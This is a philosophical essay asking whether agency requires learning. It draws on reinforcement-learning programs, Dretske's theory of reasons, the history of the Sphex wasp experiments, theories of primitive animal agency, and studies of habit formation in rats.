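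We can also describe the improved hard-wired machine as a system whose connections change. The connection in use has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, and a failure swaps the weights. Whether the machine's "output function" changes depends on whether we treat its record of past trials as part of the function or as an input. Abel and colleagues' point about the thermostat also applies here, since the same device adapts under one description and follows a fixed rule under another.

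With some settings, the learning machine behaves almost like the improved hard-wired one. If there is only one arrow, the forgetting rate is 1 and a reward adds 99 to the weight, the learner repeats a successful move with a probability of about 99%. After a failure, both weights return to 1 and it picks at random. The hard-wired machine differs mainly in that it always switches after a failure. If only the learner has agency, then agency must disappear at some point as a designer raises the forgetting rate and the reward, and it is hard to see where.

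Randomness can't distinguish systems that act from systems that don't. The designers can't predict the next move of either the learner or the random machine, yet Räz denies that the random machine has agency. He also holds that the learner could run in a deterministic world, using numbers that only look random.

His remark that the designers of the improved machine had anticipated what would happen suggests drawing the line at the designers' foresight. But Mautner and colleagues also anticipated changes, if less specifically, since they value forgetting partly because it lets their program adapt to changing environments. Foresight would also be an odd criterion, because a machine would count as an agent if a careless engineer had written the switching rule without thinking about reversals, even though it matched the improved hard-wired machine in every part.

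Makmal and colleagues draw a more promising distinction. They call an adjustment reflexive if it follows a fixed recipe and uses only recent performance, and call it adaptation through learning if it uses the system's whole history, which requires additional memory. The improved hard-wired machine stores only the result of its last response to each arrow, whereas the learner accumulates all its rewards.

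This makes a practical difference when the evidence is unreliable. Suppose the arrow is truthful on only 80% of trials. The improved machine abandons the better move after every unlucky trial, so it uses that move only 80% of the time and succeeds on 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The learner, if it doesn't forget, comes to rely on the better move and slowly approaches 80% success. The two systems do differ in how much evidence they use, but this does not show that the learner owns its mechanism, since designers also wrote the instruction to keep count.

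### Handing over control by degrees

Räz concedes that designers choose the learning rule and the layout of the network, and that this limits the learner's control. He replies that designers can give the learner more control. In an extension of the model from Briegel's group, the arrows also come in different colours, and the program adds clips to its network for features that several signals share, such as "green" or "left". It then learns which features matter.

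This ability is decisive in a game where the arrows point in four directions and no colour ever appears twice. Every signal is new to the basic learner, which stores a weight for each one but never uses it. It therefore succeeds one time in four, as a random machine would. The extended learner learns to respond to direction and ignore colour. Räz concludes that the basic learner can't act in this environment, although it could in one where colours recur. But even the extended learner's designers gave it the categories of colour and direction and the procedure for adding clips.

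Later work left more to learning, but not everything. Makmal and colleagues gave the defender a second network that adjusted the forgetting rate, either by raising it when success fell or by doing the opposite. In a game where the attacker reversed the code every 120,000 trials, this network learned over millions of trials to prefer the first policy, and the defender came to block both codes equally well. Defenders with fixed, randomly chosen settings succeeded only about 60% of the time. The designers still wrote both policies and the second network's learning rule.

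In *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* (2022), Eva, Ried and colleagues describe a program that had to predict how 27 objects, identified only by number, would behave in six experiments. From its successes and failures, it developed internal structures corresponding to mass, size and charge, although no one had supplied these properties. Eva and colleagues describe such programs as making their own decisions, because no one programs them to take particular actions in given circumstances. But they had to extend the program's design to make room for these structures.

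Letting a system change its top-level rule would require another rule above it, and a finite machine has a limited number of rules, so at least one must stay fixed. The same is true of people, since a baby cannot have learned its first way of learning. If a system had to acquire its whole mechanism to own it, no person or machine would own theirs. The thesis is therefore plausible only if acquiring part of the mechanism is enough, which makes control a matter of degree.

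Räz accepts this, and finds a similar idea in Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Dennett holds that artificial agents can gradually acquire their own reasons for acting, even in a deterministic world, as their designers hand over control. This control falls well short of human freedom, which Dennett says is "found in only one species, us" (quoted in Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings*).

If control comes in degrees, however, the improved hard-wired machine has some too. At trial 300, its own successes and failures, not its designers, determine which way it moves when it sees a right-pointing arrow. They determine only one small fact per arrow, and the learner's weights record much more. But the step from no control to a little still falls between the hard-wired machine and its improved version, whereas Räz places it between the improved version and the learner.

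Räz has a practical argument for treating the learner differently. In a maze of six by nine cells, the program receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the shortest path takes 14 steps. With a learning rule that gives more credit to recent moves, the average falls from several hundred steps to around 15. No designer supplied the path. A hard-wired program would need a stored path for every layout it might face, and the number of layouts doubles with each cell that could be either open or walled. Räz infers that learning becomes a practical necessity in complex environments. This is a good argument against storing every path, but a designer has other options. For example, a navigation program can compute a route from a map its designers never saw, without changing any of its rules.

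### Who owns a copied memory?

Three hypothetical defenders have the same learning rule and the same weights, 10 and 1. The first learned its weights in training. An engineer copied the first defender's memory into the second and typed the third's weights in by hand. All three block the attacker with a probability of 10/11, and after a reversal they need about 37 trials to get back to even odds.

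Under Räz's principle, only the trained defender owns its mechanism. The typed-in weights clearly belong to the engineer who chose them. The copied weights are harder to assign, because no designer chose them and the copy did not learn them. His contrast between what is up to the designers and what is up to the machine does not cover a mechanism that came from another machine's experience.

He could say that the copy inherits ownership, in which case a system can act without having learned anything itself, as long as one of its ancestors did. Or he could say that the copy owns nothing until it learns for itself. Then its first reward would raise the larger weight from 10 to 11, and only that last unit would be its own. Its next block would be attributable mostly to the original machine, which might no longer exist.

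"Ownership" is better understood as covering two different things. One is credit for working out the code, which depends on history and belongs to the trained defender. The other is present control over the response, and here the three defenders are equal, because the same internal weights produce the same behaviour and the same rule can revise them. Räz's argument moves from control in the present to a requirement about the past, but the copied defender has the same control as the trained one without the same past.

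### How can there be a first action?

If a system had to act before it could learn, and learn before it could act, it could do neither. Räz avoids this circle by distinguishing actions from outputs. In the first round, the designers' settings and a random generator determine the defender's move, so the move is only an output. That output can still earn a reward, which changes the weights. Learning therefore requires behaviour and feedback, but not agency.

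This account does not specify exactly when a system first acts. The chance of moving correctly is 2/3 after one reward and 3/4 after two, and no later step marks a clear threshold. Räz says only that outputs in the first few rounds do not count as actions. This vagueness is not a serious objection, since children do not become agents on a particular day either.

Luck in the early rounds is more troubling. It hardly matters in the invasion game, because only one move earns rewards and every defender that doesn't forget ends up favouring it. Suppose instead that a game rewards both moves every time. Each move the defender makes then becomes more likely, a process called Pólya's urn. After nine trials, the weight for moving right is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Some defenders will strongly prefer moving right and others moving left, although they all started out the same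 and neither move works better. No designer set these preferences. They came from interaction with the environment, but chance alone decided which move each defender came to prefer. If such preferences don't belong to the defender, then behaviour learned through experience belongs to a system only if the learning also tracks what works.

Whether a system can act also depends on how fast its environment changes. The basic learner needs about 100 rounds to reach its best performance in the game with the reversal at trial 250. Räz imagines a version that takes 300 times as long to produce each output. The world would change before this version had learned anything, and he concludes that it could never act there. The same program could act in a world that changed more slowly. Agency in his sense is therefore a property of a system in a particular environment, and examining the program alone can't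 establish it.

### Ownership without learning

The rival systems Räz considers are all artefacts, and he denies that they have control because someone else designed their responses. A bacterium has no designer, and on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition it is an agent because it maintains itself, whether or not it learns. If a system can own a mechanism by producing and maintaining it, the third step of the argument fails, even if agency requires control and control requires ownership.

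Räz might reply that natural selection fixed the bacterium's responses, much as an engineer fixes a machine's. But fixing a response in advance is different from controlling it when it occurs. An engineer who wrote a rule and has since died does not control what the machine does today, and natural selection does not steer a bacterium as it swims. The fact that a system's responses originated outside it is therefore a weak reason to deny that it has control now. Learning is one way for a machine to gain control over matters its designers would otherwise have settled, but the argument does not establish that it is the only way for a system to have control.

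## Does unlearned, inflexible behaviour show that an animal is not an agent?

Dretske had already tied agency to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), using a different argument from Räz's. He asked how beliefs and desires could explain what an animal does if its nerves and muscles already explain every movement. His answer gives learning a role that instinct cannot fill. If he is right, an animal that relies wholly on instinct never acts for a reason, even if its behaviour serves it well.

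### Why now, and why this movement?

Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of any behaviour, which explains why it happened at that moment, from its structuring cause, which explains why the trigger produced that movement rather than another. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer's mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

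Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend's house where the garage door opens by itself on a warm day. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. Someone could trace every step and still not know why the thermostat is connected to the garage door. Perhaps the friend wants to cool the house or let the dog out, or somebody connected it as a joke.

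Dretske defines behaviour as a process in which a state inside the animal, *C*, causes a movement, *M*. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. When a trained rat presses a bar because a light came on, the light is the triggering cause. Dretske claims that to explain the press by the rat's reasons, we have to say why *C* causes *M*, and so must cite a structuring cause.

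Dretske's account of reasons starts from correlation. One state indicates another if the two reliably occur together, as an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. As Ludwig (1993) notes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a state can't indicate something that is not so. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske also needs a notion of representation. An inner state represents a condition *F* if it has the function of indicating *F*. It acquires that function through a process he calls recruitment, in which it comes to cause a movement because it indicates *F*.

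An engineer connected the thermostat's metal strip to the furnace because the strip's bend indicates the room's temperature, so what the strip indicates helps explain the wiring. But this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals, which are the kind of thing Dretske set out to explain.

In the rat, training rather than an engineer connects the inner state to behaviour. At first, some state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but has no effect on pressing. When the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, it gets food, but pressing in the dark brings none. After enough rewards, the state that indicates the light comes to cause pressing, at least when the rat is hungry. If the food had depended on a sound, a different inner state would have come to cause pressing. Dretske concludes that the rat's inner state causes pressing because of what it indicates,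 and he treats it as a simple belief.

Ganson explains in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that instinct works differently. Some brightly coloured frogs are so poisonous that a predator would die before it could learn to avoid them, so the avoidance has to be innate. Suppose some of these predators become isolated where the only brightly coloured frogs are harmless mimics. The predators' inner state no longer indicates poison, but they still avoid the frogs. Dretske infers that what the state indicates makes no difference to their behaviour. By contrast, the rat would usually stop pressing if the light stopped predicting food.

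By Dretske's definition, the predators' avoidance is their own behaviour because it comes from a state inside them, but they lack a reason for it. Agency need not involve reasons, so his theory could be true even if these predators are agents.

Ganson mentions that habitual responses are an exception to the contrast, because they continue without further reward. A rat with an ingrained habit would go on pressing after the light had lost its meaning, much as the isolated predators go on avoiding harmless frogs. Dretske could reply that the rat's response still came from learning. But then the rat and the predators differ only in how their responses arose, since neither response now depends on what the inner state indicates.

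### Butterflies, insults and a five-minute-old person

Lockery and Stich first asked whether nervous systems work as Dretske's theory requires, and found a good match in the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls in its gill. Touch-sensitive nerve cells connect directly to the motor cells that move the gill. Experimenters paired the activity of one touch cell with a shock to the tail. The gill then responded more strongly to that cell, but not to another touch cell whose activity was not linked to the shock. The cell whose activity predicted the shock gained influence over the gill, as the theory requires, but through a reflex connection that already existed.

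One objection to Dretske's theory is that the resulting "beliefs" are too crude. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they feed on, and birds that eat one learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the substance. A trained bird has an inner state that responds to foul monarchs, the occasional harmless monarch and viceroys. Dretske's theory implies that the state represents only foul monarchs, because only they taught the bird to avoid anything.

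Lockery and Stich find this implausible. Suppose pressing the bar earns food only some of the times the light flashes. By the same reasoning, the rat's inner state would represent only the flashes that led to food. But the rat can't tell those flashes from the others, and it presses at all of them. If the state instead represents everything that sets it off, it can never be mistaken, and the bird that avoids a viceroy has made no error. People can be mistaken, and they can believe that an insect is a monarch, not just that it is a monarch or a viceroy.

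Ludwig objects that we could explain what people do by citing their reasons even if we were convinced that they had existed for only five minutes. Such a person might open a window because they wanted fresh air, although none of their inner states had a history of reward. Some philosophers hold that thought requires a history of contact with the world. Ludwig answers that the person can have whatever history these philosophers require, even one of thirty years, as long as it does not include recruitment. The copied defender in the invasion game posed a similar problem for Räz, since it had the same control as the trained defender but not its past.

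Ludwig also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may do nothing, return the insult, hit you or plan to embarrass you in public, depending on their other beliefs and desires. Dretske's theory explains why an inner state causes the movement it was recruited to cause, but not why the same belief leads to different behaviour at another time.

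Ludwig's last objection is that the rat's inner state gains its content too late for that content to explain how the state came to cause pressing. The state represents the light only once it has come to cause pressing because it indicated the light. The earlier fact that it indicated the light is therefore what explains how it came to cause pressing. But if past indication were enough for representation, almost everything would represent, since almost everything that lasts has indicated something at some time. Dretske replied that an inner state's content is still relevant because it points to the earlier indication. Ludwig asks why we should not then mention the earlier indication directly.

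Dretske compares a thermostat to a duke who stands up because the queen has entered the room. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* also objects that "because" has two meanings here, for which Dutch has different conjunctions. *Doordat* fits the thermostat, while *aangezien* fits the duke, since it suggests someone who considers what to do. This difference in vocabulary does not prove that there are two kinds of explanation, but it does highlight that Dretske's rat, like the thermostat, need not consider anything.

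These objections weaken both the theory and its case against treating instinctive behaviour as agency. If learning does not turn an inner state into a reason, then a lack of learning can't deprive an instinctive animal of reasons.

### Why should natural selection not count?

The ancestors of the frog-avoiding predators survived because bright colours indicated poison. If a past correlation can explain why the rat's inner state causes pressing, this older one could apparently explain why the predators' inner state causes avoidance.

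A defender of Dretske could answer that natural selection, unlike learning, changes populations rather than individuals. Selection explains why most predators in the forest avoid bright frogs, but it never rewired any one predator in response to what that animal's inner state indicated. Learning can also explain differences that selection cannot. Lockery and Stich observe that a complete description of a rat's circuits would not explain why it presses the bar when its identical twin does not. We need to know what happened to each rat.

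This difference is real, but it shows only that a learned response comes from the animal's own history. It would follow that only learned responses can be the animal's own doing if a response had to originate within an animal's life to count as its doing. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that assumption, because an animal can control a response now even if the response originated before its birth.

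Ganson argues that information also matters to inflexible behaviour because it helps explain why a response succeeds, which is a different question from what produces the response. Suppose 90 of every 100 brightly coloured frogs are poisonous. A predator that avoids them all is right 90% of the time. If harmless mimics multiply until only 10 in 100 are poisonous, the predator behaves as before but is right only 10% of the time. The colour still causes avoidance in the same way, but the colour and the predator's inner state now carry different information about poison.

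The philosopher William Ramsey compared the receptors in a reflex to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's movement carries the information that someone has pulled the trigger, but this information has no bearing on the pin's job. Ganson replies with the example of molluscs that shut their shells when a shadow falls on them. In water without predators, the shells would still shut, but to no purpose, because a shadow would no longer indicate that an attack was more likely. A gun cannot fail in this way while its mechanism works perfectly. Ganson concludes that the mollusc's sensory state has a job beyond linking the shadow to the response, and that it represents danger even though the response never varies.

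His argument shows that the success of a rigid response can depend on information. It does not answer Dretske's original question, because the predator moves the same way whether or not the information is there. One could also describe the two forests by their proportions of poisonous frogs, without mentioning representation. The philosopher Tyler Burge is similarly sceptical. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity*, he holds that people can contrive to attribute representations to plants and thermostats, but that doing so explains nothing further about them.

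Ganson's account extends to plants, which use the length of the night to time their flowering. Growers change the lighting to make them flower out of season. He distinguishes what happens to a plant, such as damage from sunlight, from what it does, such as growing towards light. Readers who doubt that plants act can still accept his narrower point that an inflexible response may be more than a link in a causal chain.

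### The wasp that repeats herself

Much of the belief that instinct is mindless rests on a story about a wasp. The female digger wasp *Sphex* stings a cricket to paralyse it and stores it in a burrow as food for her young. In a 1963 book, the engineer Dean Wooldridge described how she leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Wooldridge reported that this once happened forty times. He compared the behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer.

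Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted the passage in his *Scientific American* column in 1982. He coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and saw it as the opposite of how people think of themselves. Dennett had used the passage since 1973. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he used the wasp to illustrate a common fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously. Other writers repeated the story as a fact about all *Sphex* wasps, and one compared the wasp to a calculator adding 10 and 10.

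*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote's origins. Wooldridge probably took it from *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book also reports that an American wasp stopped repeating the routine after a while. Wooldridge omitted this wasp and did not name Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who devised the test.

Fabre published his account in 1879. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times and wrote that "her persistence vanquished mine and her tactics never varied". Every other wasp he tested in her colony was just as stubborn. In a second colony of the same species, some distance away, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three repetitions and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The wasps he tested in another place the next day never changed their behaviour.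 Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were exceptions. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for this, though it suited his belief that God had created each species with its instincts fixed.

George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who accepted Darwin's theory, repeated the test and stressed that the behaviour varied. Later researchers used other species and more systematic methods.

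| Observers | Wasps | What happened when they moved the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, first colony | One wasp repeated the routine forty times |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | A wasp gave up the routine after two or three repetitions, and others followed sooner or later |
| Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She gave up the routine after about four to seven repetitions |
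| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions, then the wasp dragged the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | Twelve repeated the routine fifteen times, ten broke out of it and nine did not finish |

Jane Brockmann's study is the most thorough. She put the prey at fifteen different spots up to eight centimetres from the entrance, in random order, and finally at the spot where the wasp had left it. The wasp always dragged it in from there, so Brockmann's final placement ended the test, and we can't tell how long the twelve persistent wasps would have continued. Five of the nine wasps that did not finish had stopped searching for their prey. When she tested fourteen wasps again, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

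The repeated visits may also have a use. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps enter the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn to turn at the entrance. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

### What a broken loop proves

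Keijzer's history shows that not all digger wasps repeat themselves endlessly. Many stop after a few rounds, and results vary between species, colonies and individuals. But some wasps are very persistent. Brockmann's explanation does not show that they are less rigid, since a fixed rule, such as a thermostat's, can be useful.

Breaking out of the loop does not show that a wasp understands her situation either. A simple mechanism could count the visits and skip the next one once the count got high enough, with no more insight than the improved hard-wired machine in the invasion game. The Peckhams' wasp did not obviously learn, either. She went in four times before changing her behaviour on the first day and seven times on the last, whereas if she had learned, she should have stopped sooner. One wasp is weak evidence, but her case illustrates that behaviour can vary without learning.

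Keijzer suggests that the wasp story is memorable because people automatically distinguish agents from mere things. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003) in which moving shapes that usually look alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. He hypothesizes that the wasp may look like a machine for a similar reason, because the cricket test puts her under the experimenter's control. If he is right, the impression comes more from human perception than from the wasp's abilities, since an experimenter can exploit a flexible animal's preferences just as reliably.

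### A spider that moves its own legs

Some philosophers attribute agency to animals without asking whether they learn or how flexible they are. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt contrasted a spider that moves its own legs with one whose legs somebody else moves. The movements could look the same, but the spider is doing something only when it moves its own legs. He thought the same contrast holds between a person raising an arm and the arm merely going up.

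*Mind and Reality Lecture 11* reconstructs Frankfurt's argument as an objection to theories that define action by intention. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention can't explain the difference between their actions and mere movements. If the difference is the same in people, intention can't explain it there either. Frankfurt proposed that an action is behaviour whose course is under the guidance of an agent.

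It is rash to assume that spiders have no intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* describes an experiment with *Portia*, a spider that hunts other spiders. From the top of a pole, the spider could see a lure on one of two ramps. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, lose sight of the lure and choose between two other poles, sometimes after walking away from the lure. It chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one, although it had never taken these routes before. This suggests that *Portia* can plan a route, though that may not be enough for having intentions.

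This creates a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, they are no counterexample to the theories he attacks. If something simpler guides their movements, the contrast in spiders may only resemble the one in people. But neither possibility supports the view that agency requires learning. The spider that walks across its web does something that the spider in someone's fingers does not, and we can recognise this without knowing whether it learned to walk.

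A harder problem for Frankfurt's definition is explaining when guidance comes from the agent, since the web also guides the spider's movements, as a road guides a driver's. Using the word "agent" in the definition doesn't explain this.

Burge's account of primitive agency (2009) addresses this problem by looking at the whole organism. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes his description of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", which must come from the organism's central capacities for behaviour. Burge's examples include swimming, eating, hunting and mating. He probably wants to include even single-celled organisms such as the paramecium, which turns its body so that its mouth opening faces its food. Proteins passing through its membrane do not count as action, because only a part of the organism is involved.

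Burge does not require beliefs, intentions or learning for agency, and he allows that agency at its simplest may be mere reaction. He excludes reflex arcs, whether rigid or flexible, because they work independently of the animal's central coordination. Shivering and sneezing involve the whole animal, but he regards them as passive for a similar reason. By this standard, a wasp that drags her cricket back for the fortieth time is acting, because finding it, gripping it and walking with it takes coordination between her senses, jaws and legs.

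Pollon objects that nobody can say what the central capacities are. Burge links them, in larger animals, to control by the central nervous system. But the brain also controls shivering, coughing and sneezing, which Burge wants to exclude. In a single cell, the nucleus is the obvious candidate for a centre, but it regulates nearly everything the cell does and does not directly steer its swimming. Pollon argues that if we broaden the idea of central capacities until it fits Burge's examples, it will fit any theory of agency and no evidence could count against it.

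The criticism is serious for Burge's boundary between active and passive behaviour. It weakens his clear cases less, since a paramecium turning towards food differs from a protein crossing its membrane wherever the boundary lies. Pollon also emphasises the whole organism, but offers a criterion that is easier to test. He counts an organism as an agent if it moves towards the best overall place for its various needs. His examples are a swimming alga and the water flea *Daphnia*, which both combine several kinds of sensory information to balance competing needs. This criterion does not require learning either.

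Fulda places single-celled organisms between machines and thinkers. He considers them too adaptive to be mere automata, but thinks they lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have. If this middle ground exists, an animal that does not reason is not necessarily a machine.

### One routine and the whole animal

On stricter accounts of agency, an agent must behave flexibly. Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, describes agents as feedback systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them and monitor the results. He finds the earliest form of such agency among human ancestors in early vertebrates. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, requires that an animal not always respond to what it perceives in the same way. An agent in her sense can try another means to an end when one fails.

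A wasp that always repeated the routine would fail Hurley's test in that situation, but a wasp that Teschner watched, number 91 in his study, seems to pass it in another. Her burrow was on a steep, sandy slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away when she let go of it to turn round. She brought it up six times and failed to grab it quickly enough. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, pulled it above the opening, held it with her legs while she turned, and drew it in. Teschner took this as evidence that at least some individuals can develop new ways of solving a problem.

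The species that repeated the routine up to twenty times, *Ammophila adriaansei*, also adjusts how much food it brings to each burrow. Each female looks after several burrows at different stages. She visits a burrow without prey, inspects the larva and the remaining caterpillars, and later brings an amount of food that suits what she found. G. P. Baerends and his wife demonstrated this by changing the number of caterpillars in plaster nests. A single inspection influenced the wasp's deliveries for the rest of that day and even the next. The cricket test alone gives no reason to expect this ability, though the wasp need not revise any rule to have it, because a model-based reflex agent could keep a similar record.

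Baerends thought that rigidity and flexibility occur in the same animal because a hierarchy of internal states governs the wasp's behaviour, and each state makes only certain actions available. Drawing in the caterpillar is near the bottom of the hierarchy, so the wasp has few alternatives while she is doing it. Decisions about which burrow to supply, and with how much, are higher up and depend on more information. If he was right, the cricket test examined the wasp at the level where she is least flexible.

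One inflexible routine therefore doesn't show that the whole animal is inflexible. To conclude that, we would need to know that its other routines are equally rigid and that it can't choose between them to suit its circumstances. A wholly inflexible animal would fail Hurley's test but might still satisfy Burge's, since it can coordinate its own movements. People are agents even though some of their responses, such as the knee-jerk reflex, are more rigid than anything in the cricket test.

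## How does learning produce rigid behaviour?

Wasps do not have to learn the routine examined in the cricket test, but learned behaviour can become just as rigid. In the invasion game, a learner that never forgot collected so many rewards for one move that it needed dozens of trials to change. Psychologists have found a different cause of rigidity in laboratory rats. After enough training, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food that it would refuse to eat, because its knowledge that the food is bad no longer affects its pressing.

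### Two kinds of control

Psychologists explain this by distinguishing goal-directed control from habitual control. Under habitual control, the lever and its surroundings trigger the press through a link between stimulus and response that contains no information about the food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of switching on a light. One person does it to read, while another does it out of habit on entering a dark room and may keep doing it after the switch has broken.

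Outcome devaluation can distinguish the two kinds of control, which look the same when a rat is simply pressing a lever. The rat first learns that pressing produces pellets. Later, it eats some pellets without having to press for them, and the experimenters inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Pressing has never led to sickness, so the rat has a reason to press less only if it combines what it learned on the two occasions. The experimenters then let it press without giving it any food, because if each press still produced the now unpleasant pellets, even a habitual rat would soon slow down.

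### A hundred rewards or five hundred

Nelson recounts a series of experiments by Adams (1982), who gave rats a pellet for every lever press until they had earned either 100 or 500. He then made the pellets sickening for half of each group and tested the rats with a lever that delivered no food. Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those with the aversion pressed significantly less than those whose pellets had stayed harmless. Among the rats that had earned 500, the aversion made no clear difference. When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less in both groups, so the longer-trained rats had also learned to dislike the pellets.

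Adams later varied the number of presses separately from the number of rewards. In these experiments, every lever press produced a reward at first, and then only one press in nine or ten did, on average.

| Presses | Pellets | Training | Pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Short | Fell |
| 500 | 500 | Long | Did not fall |
| About 500 | 100 | Two days | Fell |
| About 500 | 100 | Ten days | Did not fall |
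| About 550 | 100 | Two sessions | Fell |
| About 4,550 | 500 | Ten sessions | Did not fall |
| About 550 | 500, most of them free | About ten sessions | Did not fall |

Rats that pressed 500 times within two days did not form a habit. The rats in the last row received most of their pellets while the lever was out of reach. They pressed no more than the rats in the fifth row, but they formed a habit. Nelson infers that exposure to the reward contributes to habits, as well as repetition of the response. Time may also matter, because in the later experiments every group that formed a habit had trained over about ten days or sessions, and the other groups had trained over only two.

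In 1985 Adams's collaborator Anthony Dickinson proposed that goal-directed control dominates at first and that habitual control gradually takes over with training. The change need not be complete at any point. Even rats that responded to devaluation kept pressing the lever a little, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that this remaining pressing was already habitual.

A second test changes what the response does instead of how much the animal wants the result. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then began to supply free sugar solution, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever cut back on the one that delayed the sugar, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

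### Training that does not produce a habit

Long training does not always make a rat insensitive to devaluation. Nelson describes experiments by Colwill and Rescorla (1985) in which rats learned several responses for different rewards, and a heavily practised response remained as sensitive to devaluation as a less practised one. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reports that rats working for alcohol still pressed less after devaluation, even after at least 100 sessions. Sensitivity may also differ between responses in the same animal. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports that, after long training, mice pressed a lever regardless of the reward's value, while their licking and checking for the reward remained sensitive to it.

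The reward schedule also affects how rigid the behaviour becomes. On a ratio schedule, the animal earns a reward after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, it earns a reward for the first press after a certain time has passed, so extra presses bring little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) gave rats two sessions on one schedule or the other, with 30 rewards per session. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio groups but not in the interval groups, even when the experimenters matched the groups for how often a press earned a reward or for the time between rewards. One explanation is that a habit forms when the animal no longer experiences a link between how much it presses and how much reward it gets.

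Another explanation, which Bouton (2021) proposes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, is that behaviour becomes rigid because the animal pays less attention to it once the reward is predictable. In his laboratory, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing, and about half of the tones brought no food. The rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, although about 360 rewards can be enough to form a habit when rats can earn food without waiting for a tone. Rats given as many rewards as the first group did form a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet.

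### What a stored value can and cannot explain

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, have modelled the two kinds of control as two methods of choosing. A planner stores separate facts, such as "pressing brings food" and "food is worth 1", and combines them whenever it has to choose. The other method stores only one number for pressing, *V*, which summarises the rewards that followed it in the past. After each press, the system moves this number a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

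new *V* = *V* + 0.1 × (reward − *V*)

If *V* starts at 0 and every press earns a reward of 1, then *V* equals 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* presses. It reaches about 0.651 after 10 presses and about 0.995 after 50. Suppose the system presses as long as *V* is above 0.5, the value of doing something else, such as grooming.

Now suppose an experimenter makes the food sickening, with the lever absent, so that the food is worth −1. The planner updates that one fact, works out that pressing leads to something bad, and stops at once. The stored value does not change, because the system updates it only after a press. In a test without food, *V* falls to 0.895 after one press and 0.529 after six, and the system stops after the seventh, when *V* drops below 0.5. A system whose food was still good would also stop after seven unrewarded presses. Experimenters recognise a habit when devaluing the food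 makes no difference to pressing in this kind of test. A fixed reflex would never stop, because it has no stored value to update.

If the lever delivers the sickening food during the test, *V* falls much faster, to 0.795, 0.616 and then 0.454. The system stops after three presses. Similarly, in Adams's experiment, even the rats with a habit pressed less once they received the pellets again.

The stored value does not explain why 500 rewards produce a habit when 100 do not, because *V* is already within 0.0001 of its maximum after 100. The longer-trained rats must therefore differ in how much the stored value influences their behaviour. Bouton describes models in which an "arbitrator" chooses between planning and stored values, for instance according to which has been predicting more accurately. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) simulates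 the rat experiments on the assumption that planning is more accurate but slower. In this kind of model, a well-trained rat still has the information it needs to stop, but does not use it.

### Can repetition alone make a habit?

In *Habits without Values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig reject the idea that habits depend on stored values. Psychologists have traditionally thought of a habit as a response that a stimulus triggers without evaluation of results, and choosing actions by their stored values is still evaluation. In the paper's model, taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. Reward matters because it initially leads the animal to repeat the action.

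In a simple version of this idea, the strength of a habit moves a tenth of the way towards 1 each time the rat presses, and a tenth of the way towards 0 each time it does something else in the same situation. After 50 presses in a row, the strength is also about 0.995. But seven unrewarded presses would then raise it to about 0.998, whereas they would lower the stored value below 0.5. Bad results alone could never weaken such a habit. The rat would first have to do something else, perhaps because its goal-directed control had taken over.

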